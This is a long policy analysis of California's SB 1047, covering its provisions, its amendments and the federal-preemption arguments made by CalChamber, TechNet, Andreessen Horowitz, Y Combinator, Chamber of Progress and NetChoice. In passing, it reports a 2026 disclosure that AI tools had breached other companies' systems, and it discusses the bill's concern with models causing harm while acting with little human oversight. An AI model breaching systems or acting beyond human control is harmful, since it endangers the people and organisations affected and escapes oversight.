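# SB 1047 and the argument for leaving AI rules to Congress: trade groups and venture investors in 2024

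## What would SB 1047 have required, and what could "leave it to Congress" mean?

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required companies to take precautions against catastrophic harm before training the most powerful AI models and again before releasing them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

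Most state AI bills in 2024 regulated use, with duties or penalties for people who apply or misuse AI, while SB 1047 regulated development, with rules for those who build and train the models. MultiState, in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, called SB 1047 the clearest example of that approach among the roughly 600 AI bills then before the states.

Some opponents answered that rules of this kind were a matter for the federal government. Senator Scott Wiener had expected this argument. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office described Congress as paralysed and President Biden's executive order on AI as in doubt. But people who say "leave it to Congress" can want several different things, some of which involve no action by Congress.

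### What the bill asked of developers

The bill's duties would have applied to "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. No public model was that large. The most advanced ones had used about a tenth of that computing, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million threshold.

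SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them; and other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

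Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and tampering and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm, when it would shut the model down and who in senior management was responsible for compliance. It would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the Attorney General the full version on demand.

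Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and install safeguards. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2026. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

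The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil suits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

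### Dates and versions

The legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* gives these dates, all in 2024:

- 7 February: Wiener introduces the bill.
- 21 May: the Senate passes it, 32 to 1.
- 5 and 20 June: two rounds of amendments in the Assembly.
- 15 August: the Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it with further amendments, which appear in print on 19 August.
- 28 August: the Assembly passes it, 48 to 16.
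- 29 August: the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30 to 9.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoes it.

Letters from June and September therefore concern rather different bills. The March text, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), had no cost floor.

| Provision | March | Late June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | The same, with a $10 million floor for those who fine-tune (further train) an existing model |
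| Standard | Developer can "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or must add safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, no perjury clause |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency issues rules, under a nine-member board |
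| Outside audits | As appropriate | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory every year from 2026 |

The $100 million floor was added on 5 June. MultiState traced it to critics who worried that many smaller developers would soon pass 10^26 operations. Calvin, counsel to one of the bill's sponsors, described the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Those changes removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, and limited civil penalties to violations that led to harm or imminent risk.

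The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence cases, which courts have applied for centuries. Brookings, in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, expected the new wording to bring somewhat less rigour on safety and more legal certainty.

The date of a letter about SB 1047 matters because the bill changed. Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. As The Markup explained in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, the claim grew out of the bill's perjury clause, which punished lying to the state about a model's design or testing. The claim was exaggerated in June, and after 19 August the bill no longer contained the clause.

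### The six opponents

Two of the six are investors. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that held stakes in AI developers including OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Y Combinator is a startup incubator that takes a share of each company it admits, many of which build AI products. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Wiener published a letter accusing both of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" about the bill.

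The other four are membership organisations, with an interest in AI that comes from the companies that fund them rather than from shares they own. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represents employers across the state's economy, and it wrote about SB 1047 on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. TechNet represents technology companies through their chief executives and other senior executives. Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group that places itself on the centre-left. NetChoice is a trade association of online businesses that argues for free markets and free expression. Amazon and Google have backed TechNet, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice.

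CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress were listed simply as opponents in the Assembly committee's June register. BSA, a software trade group, had instead registered as "oppose unless amended", a formal position in Sacramento in which a group promises to drop its opposition if the bill's author makes stated changes.

### Four things an opponent could want instead

An opponent could want California to rely on federal work already under way. In mid-2024 that work consisted mainly of Biden's October 2023 executive order, the technical guidelines it required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write, and voluntary safety commitments the leading AI companies had made to the White House.

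An opponent could instead want Congress to pass a law setting binding national rules for developers. But Goldman reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on acting before the November elections.

A third possible aim is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid state rules on a subject outright.

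Finally, an opponent could want no rules on development beyond existing law, which already covers AI developers. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. Such an opponent may still support rules on how AI is used, such as penalties for fraud with AI-generated voices.

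These aims can overlap. A company might want one national law that also preempts state laws, or it might want preemption because it wants no rules anywhere.

Asking California to wait for Congress is different from asking Congress to preempt state law. A legislature that votes a bill down can pass the same bill the next year, and the other 49 states can pass their own in the meantime. Preemption takes that choice away from every state at once, and no state legislature can bring it about. California could only acknowledge the possibility, as SB 1047 did in section 22609, which said that the act would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it. A letter urging restraint in Sacramento is therefore not, by itself, evidence that its writer wanted preemption. Showing that would require a request to Congress for preemption, or at least a stated wish that Congress override the states.

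Congress can also preempt state rules without setting a federal rule. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, it barred states from regulating air fares and routes while dismantling federal control of them. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not let Congress directly order state legislatures not to legislate; a preempting statute must apply to private parties, for instance by giving airlines a right to set their own fares. Congress could still free AI developers from state rules without replacing those rules. A moratorium, which stops states from making or enforcing certain laws for a fixed period, can work in the same way.

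Congress can also set national rules and leave states free to add stricter ones. Such a law would have done little for opponents who complained of a "patchwork" of different state laws that a company must obey at the same time.

### One model under each alternative

Take a company that in July 2024 is preparing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. It passes both halves of the covered-model test. If SB 1047 had been in force in its late June form, the company would have had these duties:

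- Before training, it secures the model, builds the shutdown capability, adopts a safety protocol that gives reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk, and sends the protocol to the Frontier Model Division.
- Before release, it assesses the model for critical harm, adds safeguards, and withholds the model if an unreasonable risk remains. From 2028 it also needs an accredited auditor's certificate.
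- After release, it certifies compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days and then every year, reports safety incidents within 72 hours, and publishes a uniform price list for access to the model.

The penalty could reach 10 per cent of the development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model with $150 million in computing costs, counting only those costs, the penalties would be up to $15 million and $45 million.

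If California relies on the federal work instead, the only requirement left is reporting. The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047 but with no minimum cost. Developers would have to disclose their training plans, how they protect their models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. The reporting provisions did not require them to pass a test or hold back a dangerous model. The standing reporting rule was still unfinished in July. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a draft on 9 September, after a pilot survey earlier in the year. A president can also revoke an executive order without anyone else's approval. The Republican platform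 of July 2024 promised to repeal this one, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Congress had not passed a new law by July 2024, so while the company waited for one, it would have owed the same federal reports and had no new duties. A later federal law might have imposed lighter or heavier duties than SB 1047, and opponents who asked for "federal legislation" without describing it did not say which.

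The effect of preemption would also have depended on a statute that did not yet exist. If Congress had barred state rules on AI development and done nothing else, the company would have had no duties under SB 1047 even if Newsom had signed the bill. Only the federal reports would have remained, for as long as a president kept the order requiring them. A narrowly worded statute would have left California's general negligence law in place, but a broad one might have shielded the company from some negligence claims too.

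Under existing law alone, the company files nothing with California and needs no protocol, audit or shutdown capability. It must take ordinary care, and people injured by its carelessness can sue afterwards. The risk of lawsuits may well lead it to test the model anyway, but no official can require testing before release. Strictly, relying only on existing law also rules out the federal reports, since a duty to disclose training runs is a rule on development. An opponent who defended the executive order in 2024 therefore wanted more than existing law, even if the order required little.

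## What federal action did CalChamber and TechNet want California to wait for?

CalChamber and TechNet both defended the executive order. From March to September 2024, they told California's legislators, and then its governor, that the federal government was already addressing AI safety and that SB 1047 would interfere. They meant federal agencies' work under the order and the promises AI companies had made to the White House. The coalition never asked Congress for a law in its letters about the bill. TechNet asked Congress to override state AI laws in a separate letter a month after the veto.

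### The coalition and its letters

Ronak Daylami, a CalChamber policy advocate, signed three letters for a coalition of trade associations, and TechNet joined all three. The coalition also sent Assembly members CalChamber's *Floor Alert* on 23 August, five days before they voted. Most of these documents mention the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST that the Biden administration had set up to develop tests and guidance for advanced models.

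| Date (2024) | Sent to | Signatories | Federal work cited | Suggested alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Senate Judiciary Committee | 8, including TechNet | Executive order, NIST testing guidelines, AI Safety Institute | Let the Institute finish, then consider safety protocols tied to its standards |
| 8 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 10, including TechNet | Executive order, NIST testing guidelines | The same, with NIST in place of the Institute |
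| 23 August | Assembly members | CalChamber by name, others by logo | Voluntary commitments, executive order, the Institute's draft guidance | "A national approach" |
| 6 September | Governor Newsom | 14, including TechNet | Executive order, voluntary commitments, the Institute's standards | Possibly a California order or bill "next year" |

The coalition grew mostly by adding local chambers of commerce and regional technology groups. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) signed the March and May letters but not the September one. In its own August statement, SIIA acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but still said oversight "should be coordinated at the federal level". Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice signed none of the three letters.

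### The argument for holding back

The coalition argued that California should hold back because some dangers from AI cross national borders and so need a federal response, which the federal government was already working on. It said a separate California standard would confuse and burden developers without making anyone much safer.

The point about borders is a reason to prefer a federal rule to a state rule when both are on offer, but it does not show that a state rule is worse than none. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Silicon Valley Democrats, tried to show this in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly. They argued that California could not stop a developer in another state from publishing a model, which Californians could then get over the internet (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). But Wiener had already told Lofgren that the bill covered any developer doing business in California,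 wherever it trained its models, so a company could escape the bill only by giving up the state's market. The bill would still miss a foreign group that gave its model away and did no business in the state, but not the large American companies it was mainly about.

To support its claim of confusion, the coalition said in March that SB 1047 used concepts, such as "hazardous capability", that were not in federal guidance, though it conceded that the bill shared some of the executive order's goals. The May letter gave a better example. The order had told federal agencies to work out how cloud companies should check the identity of customers who train large models, and SB 1047 would have set similar but different checks, duplicating the work for the same customer. The coalition's other examples were duties that California would have added. It named no federal duty that a developer would have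 had to break to obey the bill.

SB 1047 also referred developers to NIST's guidance, which Wiener presented as a way for the bill's requirements to keep up with federal standards. The coalition objected to this too, because so much of the guidance was unfinished. It was complaining both that the bill departed from federal standards and that it relied on standards nobody had yet written, which is consistent only as an argument for delay.

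Like the coalition, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for venture capital firms, rested its case on federal work, although Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the best-known investors against the bill, did not. On 6 August, NVCA (2024) described the executive order and NIST's work to the Assembly Appropriations Committee in nearly the same words as the coalition's March letter, and warned of the same confusion and "patchwork". It also attacked the "reasonably exclude" standard, evidently unaware that legislators had dropped it by late June. The NVCA later signed the coalition's September letter. In its own veto request of 12 September, NVCA (2024) promised to work for consistent national regulation, again without asking for a federal statute.

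### How much of the federal work was binding?

In April CalChamber told its members that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". Of the measures CalChamber and its partners cited, only the executive order put duties on developers, and those were reporting duties.

NIST's guidelines were voluntary. In July, the AI Safety Institute published a draft on how developers could evaluate and reduce the risk of misuse. CalChamber called it "draft guidance" in the August alert. Two weeks later, in the veto request, CalChamber (2024) and its partners referred to "safety standards" that the Institute had just released. There was no penalty for breaking the White House commitments.

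TechNet had wanted much of this to stay voluntary. It asked the government to promote NIST's risk management framework as a voluntary model in both its *Federal AI Policy Framework* (2023) and its *2024 Federal Policy Principles* (2024). It thought mandatory outside audits were premature because there was no established system for accrediting AI auditors and some developers' internal audits were far better than anything outsiders offered. TechNet would presumably also have opposed a federal bill that required annual audits like SB 1047's.

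TechNet accepted new rules that filled identifiable gaps in existing law, and disclosure requirements for high-risk applications that no regulator covered. In the 2024 version of its framework, it added that any transparency rules should commit developers to giving businesses that use their models the information those businesses need to comply with the law. But the framework would mostly have regulated AI according to how people used it.

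### Did they ask Congress for a law, or for preemption?

The coalition asked for neither in its three letters or its floor alert. That proves little, because it was writing to state officials, who could provide neither. TechNet's statements to federal policymakers are better evidence.

In both the 2023 and 2024 documents, TechNet called for a "consistent risk-based federal AI framework" to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Such a framework could do this only by overriding state laws or by persuading states not to pass them, and TechNet did not say which it meant. Elsewhere in the 2024 document, it urged Congress to pass a privacy law that "preempts state law" and wanted the same for data breaches, but it did not use the word "preempts" about AI.

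On 31 October, TechNet (2024) sent the leaders of both houses of Congress its AI priorities for the last weeks of the session. It wrote that a federal strategy "must include full federal preemption". TechNet had counted 473 state AI bills so far that year, compared with 69 in 2023.

TechNet was much less specific about what would replace the state laws. It wanted "a single federal standard", common definitions, and clear responsibilities for the different companies involved in an AI system. It also asked Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law, with a focus on the science of measuring and assessing models, and endorsed two bills to that end. None of its requests would have required a developer to test a model for catastrophic risks or keep an unsafe one off the market. Congress could have granted every request and still given developers fewer duties than SB 1047 would have.

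CalChamber made no comparable request in its 2024 letters, or in the position paper it published the following January.

### The offers to accept something later

The coalition twice described circumstances in which it might accept state action. In March it suggested that California let the AI Safety Institute finish its work and then consider safety protocols tied to the Institute's standards, though it did not promise to support them.

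CalChamber and its partners went further in September. They wrote that many members had supported Newsom's 2023 executive order on AI, Biden's order and the White House commitments, and that they "would even support doing something similar in California" through an order or a bill "next year". "Something similar" could mean a lot or very little, because Biden's order included compulsory reporting while the commitments included nothing compulsory.

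After the veto, CalChamber clarified its position in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a position paper from January. It said it was open to "voluntary commitments via an executive order or bill in 2025", or to safety frameworks that did not regulate AI systems or models themselves. It ruled out another bill like SB 1047 but not every obligation, since such frameworks might require "certain best practices".

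The September letter had already called the bill "broken at its core" and objected to any law that regulated the development of the technology instead of its uses. That objection fits poorly with the argument for waiting on federal work. A later bill built on federal standards would address the concern that California was acting before those standards were ready, but waiting would not resolve an objection to regulating development at all. If that was the objection, it is hard to see why a federal law with the same duties would have been more welcome.

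### Wiener's reply and the members of Congress

Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In a 7 August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the NIST guidance the bill relied on was voluntary and did "not yet exist". She urged the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

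Wiener replied on 11 August that Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the floppy disk era, apart from its law against TikTok. Congress had failed to legislate on data privacy and net neutrality, he wrote, and California had stepped in on both. In response to the objection that standards were unfinished, he wrote that NIST had just issued a detailed draft and that companies had already promised safety testing, both to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

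The coalition replied that "the federal government IS acting", as CalChamber put it in the August alert. In September the coalition added that privacy and social media were "not nearly the same situation", because the federal government was already working on AI. But Wiener's complaint was about Congress, and the work the coalition cited was already under way in the executive branch, where a new president could stop it.

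Eight weeks after signing the September letter, TechNet gave Congress a rather different picture, writing that AI had "outpaced federal regulatory frameworks". It counted more than 150 AI bills introduced in that Congress and over 45 hearings. Both accounts can be true, since agencies were busy and Congress had not settled on a law, but the later one is close to what Wiener had been saying.

The coalition had allies in Congress. CalChamber publicised Lofgren's letter within days. On 15 August Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna and five other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described this as a rare step into state politics. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed". The coalition quoted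 her in both the alert and the veto request.

Some of these allies did ask California to wait for Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo recalled that they had often defended California's laws against federal preemption, on privacy for example, but thought that here the states "should defer to the federal legislative efforts". They were asking the state to hold back, not asking Congress to preempt it. They cited a 2020 law on AI research and fifteen committee hearings since 2019, but no pending bill that would have done what SB 1047 did. On the day of the veto, Lofgren said in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance".

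Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then asked Pelosi and the members who had sought the veto to lead on a national law. MacKenzie writes in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group wanted them to start with the parts of SB 1047 they had praised, such as its whistleblower protections.

### What happened to the federal work

The January 2025 position paper still described the federal government as "actively taking action" and cited Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked the order later that month and confirmed the revocation to Congress in March in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The order was the only measure on the coalition's list that had placed duties on developers.

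The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center was to help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so much of the technical work could continue. But Lutnick also complained that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The coalition's March 2024 suggestion that California might one day build its own requirements on the Institute's standards now looked much less promising.

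Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 with an executive order on the hacking abilities of frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order set up a classified assessment in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers who volunteer to take part are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model. Officials settled the details of the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains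 hidden* (2026).

The coalition had been warned that the 2024 election might undo the federal work, and the Republican platform already included repealing Biden's order. In their veto request, CalChamber and its partners asked Newsom not to let "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" push California into hasty policy, since the state could still act the next year. They were right that California could try again, and in 2025 it passed a narrower law, SB 53. But it could do so only while states remained free to make their own AI laws. TechNet signed the veto request on 6 September, and on 31 October it asked Congress for full preemption, which would have taken away that freedom.

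## Did Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice ask for federal rules at all?

In their 2024 statements against SB 1047, none of these four organisations asked Congress to regulate AI developers or preempt state AI laws. Only NetChoice asked Congress for anything, and its requests concerned deepfakes and privacy. The four mostly argued that lawmakers should punish people who misuse models rather than regulate how models are built. CalChamber and TechNet, by contrast, had told California that the federal government was already working on the issue.

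As with the coalition's letters, silence about Congress is weak evidence, because most of the statements were aimed at California officials. But other opponents did mention federal policy. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), signed mostly by free-market think tanks, objected in June that the bill departed from the direction a bipartisan Senate working group had suggested. None of the four signed it. Chamber of Progress quoted the letter on its campaign page, but used a passage about the harm to research.

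### Punishing misuse instead of regulating models

Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was asked in June how lawmakers should approach AI. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) answered that there should be "zero liability at the model layer". He wanted regulators to target misuse, put "AI security over safety" and speed up open-source development, in which companies publish their models for anyone to use and modify. By security he meant defence against existing kinds of cyberattack, such as phishing, and he wanted the government to invest in AI tools for that purpose.

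Taken literally, zero liability would have left developers with less responsibility than they already had under California's negligence law. The firm's website describes such posts as the views of individual staff, and its formal position was milder. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that regulation, "to the extent" it was warranted, should reduce the risk of bad outcomes without restricting innovation itself.

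Martin Casado, who leads much of Andreessen Horowitz's AI investing, argued that existing law was enough for now. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an August interview with his colleague Sriram Krishnan, he said that new rules for software should fit existing law and should respond to a "marginal risk", meaning a danger that the new technology adds to those of ordinary networked software. He thought the early internet had met the second condition because the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, had knocked out computers, and the countries that relied most on networks had become the most vulnerable. After four or five years of modern AI, he had seen no comparable new threat.

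In December, Casado repeated in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understood AI's marginal risks. That test would restrain Congress as much as California. Unlike CalChamber, Casado used the federal government as an example of doing less. He mentioned it in the August interview only to say that it had "softened" its stance since Biden's executive order while California had not.

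His test is hard to meet in practice because the safety testing and records that SB 1047 required would have produced some of the evidence he wanted to see before anyone passed a law like it.

Y Combinator sent its June letter to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees, according to Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* sets out its four objections:

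- Developers should not be liable when other people misuse their models.
- The computing threshold would soon become arbitrary, and companies outside California would escape it.
- The shutdown requirement could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development".
- The wording was so vague that judges could interpret it however they liked.

Better drafting might have dealt with most of these, but not with the objection to liability for misuse.

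Y Combinator ended its letter by asking for a "balanced approach" that would be "not more burdensome than other technologies have previously enjoyed". It did not say whether California or Congress should take this approach, or what it would require. The comparison with other technologies also leaves the acceptable burden unclear, because aircraft and medicines face far heavier rules than software does.

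Chamber of Progress had taken a similar line since the spring. In its letter of 11 March to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chamber of Progress (2024) said it supported "thoughtful regulation that addresses specific harms", but complained that the bill regulated developers "instead of addressing problematic users, or even problematic applications". It praised one part of the bill, CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for AI research. On its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the group wrote that "California too should lead, with policies that promote tech growth", which does not read as a request to leave the subject to Congress.

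On 28 August, the day the Assembly voted, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice joined six other groups in asking Newsom to veto the bill despite that month's amendments. In their joint letter (NetChoice, 2024), the groups acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but said its "fundamental problem" remained: "it regulates model development instead of misuse". As an alternative, they pointed to bills already moving through California's legislature that would hold bad actors responsible. They also quoted the eight California Democrats in the House who opposed SB 1047, but only on how hard it is for developers to control what users do.

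### How good is the distinction between development and use?

The case for regulating use is that a developer cannot foresee or control most uses of a general-purpose model, while a person planning a crime knows and controls how they will use it. Rules on development also burden every use of a model, including the harmless ones. Midha compared SB 1047 to making carmakers liable for accidents caused by drivers who had modified their cars.

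But carmakers must meet federal safety standards before they sell a car, and they can be liable for a defective design even when the driver was careless. Punishing the user also does little good after a mass-casualty attack, especially if the attacker is dead, abroad or unable to pay. The developer may be the only party able to test a model and add safeguards before anyone misuses it.

SB 1047 also covered serious harm from a model acting with little human oversight. There may then be no malicious user to punish, so rules on misuse would not cover every case. The four organisations answered that this would not happen, or not soon. Midha thought it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue, and Chamber of Progress called such scenarios "speculative fiction".

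The August letter called the bill's harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill covered only models larger than any then available to the public, so the record of existing models could not show whether the larger ones would cause such harm. The letter also cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. But most of the harms listed in SB 1047 involved people using models as tools, which does not require a model to learn independently.

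Like the CalChamber coalition's objection to regulating development, the argument applies just as much to a federal SB 1047.

### What NetChoice asked of Congress

On 12 March 2024, Carl Szabo, NetChoice's vice president and general counsel, testified about deepfakes before a House subcommittee. He argued in *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (Szabo, 2024) that "AI is Already Heavily Regulated" through laws on health, credit, discrimination, fraud and consumer protection. He wanted lawmakers to fill particular gaps in those laws rather than add a new layer for AI.

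Szabo's testimony has a section headed "New federal laws regarding AI can only come from Congress, not the Executive Branch". Despite its heading, the section attacked Biden's executive order rather than calling for federal legislation. Szabo called the order unconstitutional under the major questions doctrine, which says agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. CalChamber and TechNet soon cited the same order as a reason for California to hold back.

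Szabo did ask Congress for new laws. He attached drafts of two bills, one to make clear that federal law on child sexual abuse material covers AI-altered images of real children, the other to outlaw sexual deepfakes distributed to coerce, harass or intimidate someone. Both would regulate how people use AI. He also wanted a federal privacy law that "preempts the current patchwork of state laws" on privacy, which he described as a foundation for trustworthy AI. He did not ask Congress to preempt state laws on AI.

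He wanted "guidelines and incentives" for developers on transparency, accountability and security "instead of rushing to restrict AI development itself". The closest he came to proposing a duty was saying that developers "must employ" strong cybersecurity to protect personal data.

After the veto, another NetChoice lawyer gave a state much the same advice. On 15 October, Cleland (2024), in *Testimony*, urged a Wisconsin legislative committee not to rush "to restrict AI development itself" and repeated many of Szabo's passages word for word. He praised Wisconsin for passing its own deepfake laws and did not suggest that it wait for Congress. NetChoice accepted state laws on misuse but wanted both the states and Congress to leave AI development alone.

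### Wiener's letter and the argument about prison

Wiener (2024) answered the two investors on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He first addressed Y Combinator's claim that the perjury clause could send developers to jail. He replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a wrong prediction or an honest mistake would not count.

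Jaikumar Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, replied in the firm's letter of 2 August. He conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, which refutes Y Combinator's version of the claim. His own version was narrower. A company officer would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, and to the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them. These are matters of judgement, and Ramaswamy feared that an officer who left out a remote danger might be prosecuted.

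That still seems unlikely, because the officer would have to know the statement was false. He argued more persuasively that cautious lawyers would tell companies to list every imaginable risk, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. He cited research which found that beyond a certain point, extra financial disclosures made analysts' decisions worse.

Wiener and Ramaswamy also disagreed about civil liability. Wiener argued that the bill added little. Anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, he said, while SB 1047 let only the Attorney General sue, and only if a catastrophe followed. He overstated how narrow the bill was, because until the August amendments, civil penalties did not depend on any harm. Ramaswamy replied that existing liability was limited, because software contracts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. But people injured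 in an attack on a power grid would not be suing over a purely financial loss, and they would probably have no contract with the developer.

Wiener said that neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Y Combinator "has provided a realistic alternative" for reducing the risk of catastrophic harm. Y Combinator was one of the first groups he consulted, in 2023, and he was still waiting for detailed proposals from both firms.

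A month later, Andreessen Horowitz offered to keep talking and said it favoured an approach consistent with "expert recommendations and global best practices", without naming any. Ramaswamy made specific complaints that could have led to amendments. He noticed, for instance, that the shutdown duty covered original models even outside the developer's control, and the final text limited it to copies the developer controlled. He did not propose another way to prevent catastrophic harm, in California or in Congress. Midha's plan to invest in defences was a kind of alternative, but it would have required nothing of developers.

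### The constitutional argument

Ramaswamy also argued that SB 1047 would be unconstitutional. Under this argument, California could not enforce the bill even if Congress never passed a law on AI.

The constitutional argument for leaving AI rules to Congress starts from the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. The Supreme Court has long held that the clause also limits the states when Congress has not acted, and lawyers call this implied limit the dormant Commerce Clause. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a case about Arizona's packing rules for cantaloupes, the Court set out a balancing test for laws that treat local and outside businesses alike. Such a law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

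Andreessen Horowitz described SB 1047's burdens as "tremendous" and its benefits to California as "essentially nil". Ramaswamy argued that the benefits were so small because federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish attackers, whereas SB 1047 was meant to stop models from helping them. A court would probably give some weight to California's attempt to prevent mass casualties. Ramaswamy also left out the word "clearly" when he summarised the legal test, which made it sound easier to meet than it is.

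Ramaswamy then cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) to show that a majority of the Supreme Court still accepted the balancing test. A majority did, but California won the case. The state had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very cramped conditions, wherever the farm was, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Court refused to strike down the ban merely because it changed how businesses operate elsewhere. The decision supports Ramaswamy's claim that the test survives, but it also suggests that challengers will have difficulty winning under it.

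Ramaswamy also objected that nothing in SB 1047 limited it to developers that did business in California or had some other connection with the state. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. Wiener had said the bill covered anyone doing business in California, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work".

Ramaswamy was right that the bill defined a developer by what it trained, without mentioning California. The state's main privacy law, by contrast, expressly applies to companies that do business there. But the omission was probably less serious than he suggested. The presumption is a rule for interpreting statutes, and a court that finds no territorial limit in the text will normally read one in before it considers striking the law down.

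### Could the bill reach too far and still be easy to escape?

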